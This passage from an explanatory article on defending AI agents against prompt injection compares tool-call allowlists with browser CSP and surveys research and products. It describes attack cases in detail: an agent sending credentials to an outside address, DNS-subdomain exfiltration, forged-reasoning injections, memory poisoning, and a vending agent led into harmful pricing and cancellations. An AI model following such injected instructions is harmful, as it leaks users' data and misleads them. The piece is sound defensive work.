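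The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything and 54% in the group with the model. The difference between the standing-rules group and the model group could be due to chance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled little in advance. When the assistant asked about unrequested actions, participants approved two thirds of them. The study used no attacker or real accounts, so people might be more careful with their own money.

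A website's developers could also write rules, since they know what each request to the site does. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that sites publish a map for agents describing what each request does, much as they already publish a CSP. The map would identify one request as adding a login key to an account, for example, and another as posting a comment. A browser extension enforces rules based on the map, and a model chooses the rules that fit the user's task, with over 94% accuracy in the paper's tests. This could protect a shop's customers from instructions hidden in product reviews, but each site would have to publish its own map, and an attacker's site could publish one that permits everything. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a simpler file that agents follow voluntarily, so it would not restrain an agent that ignored it.

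Several people or systems can help write a policy if the company's own rules set the outer limit and the others can only narrow it. An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why that limit should not depend on the user's request. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included ordinary setup steps and an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A fixed block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft, which a policy derived from the request might have permitted.

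### Policies written by a model

A model can write a policy for every task, which no security team has time to do. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that works this way. The model receives the user's request and facts that the developer trusts, such as folder names and colleagues' addresses, but it never reads the contents of emails. It writes a rule for each tool, with a reason that a person can check. Ordinary software then enforces the rules.

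In the paper's example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets it send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It also forbids deleting emails. The recipient rule has the same effect as a fixed rule that allows only company addresses. The subject rule adds little protection, since an injected instruction can include that word.

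Tsai and Bagdasarian ran an agent on 20 file and email tasks, five times each. On average it completed 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security flaws to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out whatever the urgent emails requested. The experiment used one attack and tasks the researchers had invented, so it shows that the idea can work but not how reliably.

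A generated policy can also look right and permit too much. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model on translating written access rules into a policy language in one step. Of the rules that should have denied access, the model got 62.5% wrong, and it left out the ownership condition in 60% of the rules that had one. Without that condition, a rule for "the assigned nurse" can become a rule for every nurse. These figures come from the baseline that the paper's method was meant to beat, and a more careful procedure would probably do better.

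Syntax checks don't catch such errors. After automatic repairs, 99–100% of the policies generated in *Reparo* (2026) passed validation, but passing only means that a policy is well formed. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a valid policy that covers everything matching `project-*` when the developers needed only `project-data/*`.

### Policies learned from normal use

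A company can record what an agent does and permit that, instead of predicting what it will need. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) recorded 60 normal runs each of a research assistant and an IT support agent. Their software grouped similar inputs and turned each group into a text pattern. It also recorded the order of the tool calls and permitted only the sequences it had seen.

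In the tests, the learned policies caught 18 of 20 misleading requests and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 normal ones. Rejecting 10% of normal requests would be a nuisance in an office, and 20 attacks are too few to measure the miss rate precisely.

With only ten recorded runs, the software produced a pattern for the file-writing tool that accepted any text. Even with more runs, somebody has to read the patterns. Abaev and colleagues describe a rule they print as limiting an agent to text files in two folders, but the last alternative in its pattern matches any name, so the rule permits every text file whose path contains no spaces.

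The method also assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the recording. If the office assistant emailed a file to an attacker that week, the software could record the attacker's address as a normal recipient. The recording will probably miss rare but legitimate work, such as a report that staff send once a year, and the policy will then block it.

### Rules in a general policy language

Companies can now buy the software that checks calls. In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a product that lets a security team change the rules without touching the agent's code. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language that does much the same job as Progent's. The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits. A rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits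 it, so adding a prohibition can only restrict the agent further.

Cedar has no loops, so other software can translate its rules into formulas and prove things about them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives two examples of rules that such software flags. One permits a refund only if the customer is both Gold and Platinum, which is impossible. The other permits a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order.

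The software can also compare a policy before and after an edit. Suppose a rule permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. An administrator changes the exception to "limited editions in orders of more than 200". An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old policy blocked, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter. The software reports that the new policy is more permissive.

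These proofs can't show that the rules match what the company wants, so a rule that permits payments to the wrong supplier can pass every check. The rules are also limited by the information available to the gateway. A Cedar policy can use the values in a call and facts about the signed-in user, but AWS does not let it read most other context. The office assistant's harness would therefore have to check for itself that a recipient's address appears in the user's request. AWS also supports a second language, Dogwood, which can take earlier calls into account. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that a Dogwood rule can require an approval before a transfer or keep a running total under a budget.

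### The office assistant's full policy

The company writes its own policy and has no model adjust it for each task. It combines the rules from the earlier sections:

```
answer-images:   none
answer-links:    https://help.company.example
fetch-live:      https://help.company.example
                 https://rates.bank.example/today   (exact address, nothing added)
fetch-stored:    any page already in the search provider's index
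redirects:       check each new address against fetch-live
name-lookups:    only for hosts in fetch-live

read-mail:       allow
search-files:    allow
discard-draft:   one file from the user's drafts folder
send-mail:       to, cc, bcc   each address must appear in the user's request;
                               otherwise ask the user

anything else:   refuse
```

The list is short enough for one person to read in a minute, which makes mistakes easier to find.

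### From logging to enforcement

The company can introduce the policy much as a website introduces a CSP, by first having the harness log what it would have refused without blocking anything. AgentCore offers this for a single rule or for the whole policy. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends counting the requests whose outcome a new rule would change. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't interrupt current work, but that doesn't show that the rule stops attacks, because there may not have been any. The company should therefore send a few harmless test attacks and check that they appear in the log.

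A rule that only logs violations does not protect the assistant. The company can enforce the rules that disrupt the staff's work little, such as the ban on images, from the first day and log violations of the rest. It can also run the trial with a few people who handle no sensitive data.

A person then reviews each call that the policy would have refused and finds out what the user was trying to do. If the reviewer permits everything in the log, the policy will allow the calls made by any attack during the trial. The log may also contain injected instructions, so an agent asked to summarise it needs the same precautions. After the exercise with the employee, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in an internal Slack channel, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent read it.

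Once the remaining refusals are acceptable, the company enforces the policy. If a rule then causes problems, the company can switch that rule back to logging only while fixing it. The company should keep auditing the calls the policy allows, because any missed attacks will be among them. Anthropic warns that the log of a successful theft may show only an ordinary, authorised call.

### An invented week of 2,000 calls

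Suppose the assistant proposes 2,000 tool calls in the first week of enforcement, and investigators later establish which ones followed injected instructions. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Allowed | Put to the user | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate calls | 1,841 | 70 | 49 | 1,960 |
| Calls following injected instructions | 6 | 4 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 1,847 | 74 | 79 | 2,000 |

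The policy refuses 49 of 1,960 legitimate calls, or 2.5%. Of these, 31 were for live web pages not on the list, 12 were attempts to delete files outside the drafts folder, and six were requests for earlier exchange rates. The company can allow the exchange-rate requests by permitting a date in the bank's address, which would lower the rate of refusals to 2.2%. The 31 web pages are on many different sites, and adding them all would create the kind of long list that failed under CSP.

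The policy refuses 30 of the 40 malicious calls (75%), all of them attempts to fetch the attacker's pages or delete project files. It allows six (15%). Three searched for salary data that never left the company, two discarded drafts, and one sent a colleague an email that the user had requested, with a malicious link added.

The other four malicious calls were attempts to email an attacker, and the harness asked the user to approve each one. Suppose users approve three of them, along with all 70 legitimate requests. Nine of the 40 malicious calls then get through (22.5%), and the worst losses come from the three malicious emails that users approved.

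An attack can take several calls, so these rates do not show how many attacks succeed. Suppose the 40 calls came from ten planted emails. Three emails led to a theft that a user approved, one to the loss of the two drafts, and one to the malicious link. Half the emails therefore did harm, even though the policy refused three quarters of the calls. A false answer like the one in attack D would not appear in the table, because the agent makes no forbidden call.

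The refusals are also an unreliable sign of an attack. Of the 79 refused calls, 49 (62%) came from staff doing their jobs. Legitimate calls outnumber malicious ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly refusing even a small share of them produces more refusals than the attacks do.

### How people answer permission prompts

In the invented week, users approved 73 of 74 requests. Real users of Claude Code approve nearly as large a share. Anthropic first reported that they approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely.

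Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. At one point in each session, a prompt asked the tester to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than real developers because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with a model that reviews each command, which blocked 89% of the dangerous ones. The drop in refusals during a session is still a good reason to ask for approval rarely.

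A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts, because a command that cannot reach anything important does not need approval. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox, the number of prompts fell by 84%. That figure does not measure safety, but a user who sees eight prompts a day instead of 50 is more likely to give each one some attention.

People who tire of prompts also add permanent exceptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which lets the agent do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. In automatic mode, Claude Code now ignores the broadest permanent exceptions.

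For the office assistant, the company could let users approve a recipient once but not permanently. If the same legitimate request recurs, an administrator can decide whether to add a rule. Each exception should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date, so it lapses unless somebody still needs it.

### Keeping the policy current

The company should regularly review its listed hosts for lapsed domains, like the one on Salesforce's list, and for new public forms, file uploads and relays. It should also remove hosts that nobody has used since the last review.

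Tools change as well, and many agents get theirs from outside servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed the description, software packages or network addresses that they advertise, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping the same registry name. An allowlist that contains only the server's name would not detect the move.

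Most of these changes are probably innocent. Descriptions alone change less often. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study by Bharti in which descriptions changed on 8.6% of 19,099 servers over 89 days. But an attacker can offer a useful tool and alter it once people trust it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), the programs that connect agents to these servers do not warn users when a tool's definition changes.

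The harness can store a hash of each approved tool's definition and refuse the tool if the hash no longer matches, as CSP does with inline scripts. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) recommends tying approval to the exact content in this way. It also recommends rechecking every server periodically, because checking only those that have changed before misses servers that change for the first time.

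A matching hash of a tool's definition does not guarantee that the tool still behaves the same way, because a remote server can run new code behind the same description. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical test calls to 59 tools and repeated them a day later. Four tools behaved differently, but three of those belonged to a weather server, whose answers ought to change. Repeated test calls can therefore reveal changes that a version number does not show, but somebody has to decide whether those changes matter. Where possible, the company can run its own copy of a tool, which will not change until the company updates it.

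Any change to the policy can also break something that worked. The company can keep a file of past calls with the correct decision for each and run them all through a new version before using it. *VEPA* (2026) uses this kind of replay for a policy that a model keeps revising. The model proposes a rule, and other software checks that the rule fixes the new failure without undoing earlier decisions.

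The office assistant must not be able to edit its own policy, just as Claude Code's sandboxed commands cannot edit its settings. The policy should be somewhere that none of the assistant's tools can write to, under an account the assistant cannot use. The harness must also load the right policy file. Claude Code once read settings from a project's folder before asking the user whether to trust that folder, so an attacker could put a command in those settings that would run as soon as a developer opened the project. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code read the settings only after the user agrees.

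### Testing that the policy works without the model

If a company asks its agent to send data to a forbidden address and the agent declines, the test shows only that the model declined. The harness may never have received a call to check. To test the policy, the company has to take the model's judgement out of the experiment:

- Replace the model with a short script that proposes forbidden calls directly. The harness should refuse every one.
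- Propose the same call after several different conversations, including one in which the user seems to have authorised it, while keeping the actual request and the policy the same. The decision should not change.
- Delete every mention of the policy from the model's instructions and repeat the script. The harness should still refuse the same calls.
- Set up a harmless server that is not on the list and try to reach it through an image, a redirect, a name lookup and each tool. Check the logs of that server and its name server, because the agent's own report may be wrong.
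- Use every tool to try to edit the policy file, then restart the agent and check that the harness loads the approved version.
- Turn off the program that checks the calls. The agent should stop being able to use its tools. If the tools still work, the calls have another way through.

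## Where the comparison with browser policy breaks down

A browser can stop an attacker's script from running, whereas an agent's harness can block a forbidden call but cannot stop the model from following an instruction it has read. The browser also prevents the script from accessing other sites' data, and it enforces a policy written by people who know what their page needs. An agent lacks these advantages or has weaker versions of them, though the harness partly compensates.

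### No separate step for running instructions

A browser sorts a page into text, images and scripts, and passes the scripts to a separate program, the JavaScript engine. If the page's CSP does not permit a script, the browser never passes it to the engine, so the attacker's code does not run.

A language model has no such handover, because it processes an email in the same way as the user's request. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that this makes the common comparison with SQL injection dangerous. Databases already separate commands from data, whereas training a model to rank its instructions is an attempt to add a separation that the technology lacks. David C therefore thinks developers may never prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection.

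David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker does not have. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the attack less likely or less harmful. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

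Engineers have added a separation between code and data to existing technology before. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, a blog post by someone who works on security at Microsoft, explains that ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers used this to pass off data as code, until processors gained a way to mark memory as not executable. CSP was a similar late addition to the web. The author does not know whether a language model could have the same separation. Both earlier fixes could place their check where something is run rather than read, a distinction that today's language models don't have.

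An agent's policy can therefore copy CSP's rules on where a page connects, but not its rules on which scripts run. This is why every line of the office assistant's policy concerns an address, a tool or a value.

This matters less than it might seem, because a model's output does nothing until other software acts on it. An injected script can use the page's data and many browser functions as soon as it runs, so CSP has to block every route by which the script could send data out. It failed to block the domain name lookups that Van Acker and colleagues tested. An instruction injected into the office assistant can act only through five tools and an answer window, so in this respect an agent is easier to confine than a web page.

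David C recommends concentrating on controls of this kind, in ordinary software, and suggests judging the danger by imagining that the attacker can use the tools directly. Under the office assistant's policy, such an attacker could discard drafts, search the files and email anyone named in the user's request, but would need the user's approval to email the search results to a stranger.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this emphasis. Its researchers built an attacking program that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds, and ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But Rahman and Kim had a model encode a secret to get it past a filter that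 searched for it, so the absence of leaks may partly reflect which methods the attacking program tried.

### Marks that a model can ignore

A nonce shows that the site itself put a script on the page. Several researchers have tried to mark instructions in the same way, so that an agent would follow the user's request and ignore any instructions in a stranger's email.

*Signed-Prompt* (2024) was an early attempt to distinguish authorised commands from others by giving them a signed form. The model learns to produce different outputs for signed and unsigned commands, and a separate program acts only on the outputs for signed ones. This last check is outside the model, but it works only if the model has produced the right output.

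In *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025), software labels each piece of the input as trusted or untrusted and cryptographically signs the label together with the text. A gateway verifies the signatures before the model receives anything, and rejects the input if any signature is invalid. An attacker cannot sign a false label, and the gateway caught every forgery in the tests.

However, an attacker can attack without forging a label. The gateway passes on an email correctly labelled "untrusted", and the defence then depends on the model treating it that way. When Peh explained the labels to two models, successful attacks of this kind fell from 260 in 300 attempts to none. Peh tested only two types of attack and calls the result a proof of concept.

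*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) combines signed prompts with formal rules about what agents may do. The paper reports detecting every attack in a test set covering six categories, with no false alarms. Rajagopalan works for a security company, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing. The paper also proves that even a hostile agent cannot violate the organisation's policies. That guarantee covers only what the agent does, so a model could still believe an unsigned email.

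When a browser checks a nonce, it compares two strings, and nothing else on the page affects the result. An attacker with a trillion guesses at a 128-bit nonce would have about three chances in 10²⁷ of finding it. A model processes a label together with the attacker's text, and the attacker can keep rewriting that text until the model follows it despite the label. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. All 200 attempts against the same model failed in a restricted coding environment, so the danger depends heavily on the setting.

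Most developers use simpler marks, putting delimiters around untrusted text or converting it to Base64, which represents any data with 64 ordinary characters. Chrome for Developers considers delimiters suitable only for low-risk uses, because an attacker who guesses the closing delimiter can write it into the text. Base64 prevents this by encoding any forged delimiter along with the rest of the text, but it makes the text about a third longer. Chrome for Developers still classes both as probabilistic defences. The model has to decode Base64 text to use it, and may then follow instructions it contains.

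In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested such marks against an attacker who adapts. They used the AgentDojo benchmark to test spotlighting, which marks text with special delimiters and tells the model how to treat it. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a program that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

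*LTBD* (2026) uses delimiters that the model learns in training. Attackers who knew all the delimiters and forged them did hardly better than those who simply wrote an instruction. But the test used the same five forgery patterns as the training, and a real attacker could try a new one.

### Why style can outweigh a label

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for these failures. Role markers in a model's input label each part as the user's words, a tool's result or the model's own reasoning. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect these roles. They used identical text under different markers, so the probes could learn only what the markers changed.

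The researchers then gave one model a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the probes rated the reasoning passages as 85% likely to be the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words. The model seemed to identify its own reasoning by its style and to disregard the markers.

An injection is more likely to succeed if the attacker writes it in the style of the model's reasoning. In a test where an agent summarised a web page, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. Injections with forged reasoning succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts. In a separate chat experiment, rewording the forgeries to remove the model's style but keep the argument cut their success rate from 61% to 10%.

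These were older models, and OpenAI has since trained newer ones against forged reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that success rates for one class of these attacks reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1 but stayed below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether the newer model has learned to respect the labels or to recognise this kind of forgery. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly do the latter, which would leave models open to attacks in an unfamiliar style.

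### Training a model to rank its sources

Early results for training models to ignore instructions in untrusted data were misleading. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, one such method. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate to 96% with attacks that adapted to the defence.

In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) blame the way such methods score a model's answers. A model may answer the user's question properly and then carry out the injected instruction, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which part was wrong. Their method scores every token. The model in training answers an input that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same input without the injection and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. Training encourages the tokens that the copy would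 have been likely to write and discourages the others.

The attacker in their main test was another language model, trained separately against each defence and allowed ten attempts per example. It succeeded on 94.0% of examples against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. SecOPD's average score on ordinary tasks matched the undefended model's. However, the attacks in that test only tried to change the text of an answer. For tool use, the researchers ran only fixed attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time.

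OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, a model it had built to find successful injections. Afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had trained against that attacker. TechRepublic reports that Sol's average failure rate on OpenAI's tests of indirect injections was 3.77%.

Training can therefore make attacks much rarer, but it does not provide the kind of guarantee a nonce does. Peng and colleagues still advise developers to restrict an agent's actions. They also assume that the system knows which parts of the input are trusted, and say that their method cannot protect an agent that has to work this out from context. The office assistant has to do this when a user asks it to deal with the requests in a colleague's email.

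A label is more dependable when ordinary software reads it instead of the model. The harness can use a verified sender's name to decide whether an address in an email may become a recipient, as ROPE does with its record of where values came from. Signatures like Peh's could help keep these labels accurate as text passes between systems. The model might still act on the attacker's email, but the harness would reject the address as a recipient.

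### All the sources in one context

CSP relies on the same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps sites' data apart, so it only had to deal with what happened inside a page. But an agent puts its emails, files and web pages into one input, and the model can use any of them in its next tool call.

In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes its attacks on several browsers with built-in agents. It does not name the browsers because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. The agents used the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites, so an instruction planted on one site could make the agent collect private data from another and send it to the attacker. Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an older attack in which one site makes the browser act on a second site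 where the user is logged in.

In another attack, an agent summarising a page opened a login link and silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. Anything the user then typed there could reach the attacker. Lists of permitted sites did not always prevent leaks either. One leak worked by putting data into made-up subdomains of a permitted site, so that anyone able to watch unencrypted DNS lookups could read it. The office assistant's policy prevents this by matching the exact host name before any lookup.

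Trail of Bits proposes a version of the same-origin policy for agents. The harness keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, counts each file as a separate origin, and limits requests accordingly:

| Origins in the conversation | Permitted requests | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | The user asks for exchange rates, and the assistant opens the bank's page |
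| One | Only to that origin | After reading the help site, the assistant can open more pages there |
| Several | None | After reading the help site and a file, the assistant cannot contact any site |

The last rule exists because nobody can tell which source influenced the model's output. The rule would stop attack A, because the agent would have read both mail and files before it tried to contact the attacker's site. It would also prevent a lot of ordinary work, such as comparing two websites and then opening a third.

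Email is harder to fit into the scheme. If the harness treats each sender as an origin, a morning's mail contains several origins, so the assistant can't send anything after reading it. If the harness treats the whole mailbox as one origin, the assistant can still send mail, and attack C may succeed. Trail of Bits found the same problem on Instagram. Its researchers sent a user a direct message containing instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts or parts of other messages. If the agent could write in Instagram's chat, it could send the data there without making a request to a second site.

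Block's *Agent Guardrails and Controls* is based on a different browser mechanism, cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), which lets a server specify which other sites may use it. Block, which develops an agent called goose, compares the model to an untrusted web page, the harness to the browser and each tool to a server. The harness records which tools have run since the user's last message. If the model then proposes another call, an earlier tool's result may have prompted it, so the harness runs the call only if the rules allow it to follow those earlier tools. Otherwise, the harness stops or asks the user.

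A company could write these rules as a table of ordered pairs. Five tools require 25 decisions and 33 tools require 1,089, which is manageable compared with the billions of possible combinations of 33 tools. If `read-mail` may not lead to `discard-draft`, the attacker's email cannot make the assistant discard drafts. But staff often want the assistant to read a message and answer it, so the table must allow `read-mail` to lead to `send-mail`, which also allows attack C. The company therefore still needs its rule about recipients. Block published the proposal without test results.

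Both proposals categorize text by its source, which is often too broad. One mailbox contains messages from colleagues, suppliers and strangers. text/plain notes that well-known sites also carry comments, advertisements and extracts from elsewhere. A browser has the same problem within a single site, because the message board's pages mix its programmers' work with strangers' posts. CSP handles this by controlling scripts, but an agent's policy cannot do that.

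The harness has one advantage here because it delivers all text to the model and can keep some of it separate. It can start a new session for a different task, or limit the sites involved, as Chrome does with its sets of origins. Trail of Bits recommends running an agent's web tools in a separate browser that is not logged in to anything. This removes most of the private data an attacker could collect, but also much of the convenience that attracts people to these products.

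### Needs that appear during the task

A website's developers can list what their page loads because they wrote the page. An agent's needs depend on what its users ask for and what it finds along the way. In AgentDyn, a strict tool list made agents fail nearly every task. A company can't simply list the good sites, either. text/plain's author works on SmartScreen, Microsoft's service for blocking dangerous sites, and says its closest equivalent to a list of trustworthy sites is a list of those with the most traffic. Blocking known bad sites doesn't solve the problem, because new ones appear constantly and the service would probably not recognise a site that contained an injection.

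The same post describes what users lose when an agent is tightly confined. A user might want an agent to book a restaurant, order flowers and email a reminder to their partner. An agent without access to the user's accounts or data can't do this, and most people would prefer a product that can.

The contrast with websites is easy to exaggerate, though, since Airbnb and Google both struggled to predict which scripts their own pages would need. An agent can also cope with a refusal better than a web page can. When CSP blocked the inline scripts on Mozilla's site, some menus were empty. A harness that refuses a call can tell the model why, and the model can then try a permitted route or ask the user, so a mistaken refusal may delay the task by only a few seconds.

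### A false answer that breaks no rule

Attack D shows that an agent can do harm without making a forbidden call. The user asks where negotiations with a supplier stand. The model proposes reading the mail and searching the files, and the policy allows both. The results include the attacker's email, and the model follows the instructions in it and writes that the supplier has accepted the company's price. The harness checks the answer for images and unlisted links, finds none, and displays it.

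An allowlist cannot stop injected text from making an agent give its user false answers. CSP cannot stop a stranger from posting a lie on a message board either, but visitors can see who wrote the post, while the agent presents the lie as its own answer. Trail of Bits made agents state that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon and recommend a company that doesn't exist. The planted text also included an instruction to describe the document as something harmless if the user asked for a summary.

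An action can also do harm while staying within its limits. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack a live agent that ran a vending machine in its office. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed, and ordered an item worth over $100 to sell at the same price. It also cancelled another customer's order. The agent obeyed the price limit, but that limit was the same for a chocolate bar and an expensive gadget. A minimum based on each item's cost would have prevented both low prices, and a check on who had placed the order would have prevented the cancellation.

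The company has no similar check for the truth of a sentence, but it can control what the model reads before writing it. If the user names the supplier, the harness can return only mail from the supplier's verified addresses:

```
read-mail:   if the request names a correspondent,
             return only mail from that correspondent's verified addresses
```

The attacker's email then never reaches the model. The file search needs a similar limit, because a file from outside the company could contain the same false statement. These limits help only when the user's question identifies its sources, so they would not help with a summary of the whole morning's mail. They also would not help if the attacker had taken over the supplier's account.

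For other questions, the harness can use its own record of calls to list the messages the assistant opened, with their senders, beside the answer. A user might then notice one from a stranger. Trail of Bits suggests displaying the exact text the model received, which would expose hidden instructions, but expects few people to read a long document closely. The user should open the supplier's own email before signing an order.

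### A false entry in the agent's memory

The office assistant carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Suppose the company adds a `save-note` tool so that staff don't have to repeat themselves. The harness stores the notes and adds them to the model's input in every later session.

The attacker's email now tells the agent to save a note that the supplier has accepted the price. The allowlist permits the call because `save-note` is on it, and the call contacts no website and deletes nothing. The user deletes the email the next week, but the note remains. A month later, a colleague asks the agent to draft the order, and the agent takes the price from the note. If the staff share their notes, the email can mislead all of them.

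The note could also give a false address for the supplier's accounts department. When a user asks the assistant to send the department a contract, the harness prompts the user for approval because the address does not appear in the request. The rule works, but the user may well approve the address because it looks plausible and the assistant seems to have had it for weeks.

Block proposes deleting tool results from the model's input between the user's messages, so that an old email cannot influence a later request. The agent can read the email again if necessary. But Block acknowledges that this leaves the agent's own words in place. If an injected instruction gets the agent to repeat it in a reply, the instruction stays in the conversation and will probably defeat the control. A saved note remains even after the conversation ends.

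Here the harness can help more than it could with attack D, because saving a note is a tool call. It can check the text before storing it, as ROPE's designers require for any record that later calls will trust. A strict rule for the office assistant would be:

```
save-note:   the whole note must appear word for word in the user's own messages;
             otherwise show the note and its sources, and ask the user
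```

The attacker's claim about the price appears only in an email, so the harness would show it to the user with the sender's name. Each note should also keep its date and source, so that an administrator who discovers a malicious email can delete everything saved from it. The drawback is that the assistant will also have to ask the user before saving useful facts from email, such as a message from Dana that she is away until Monday.
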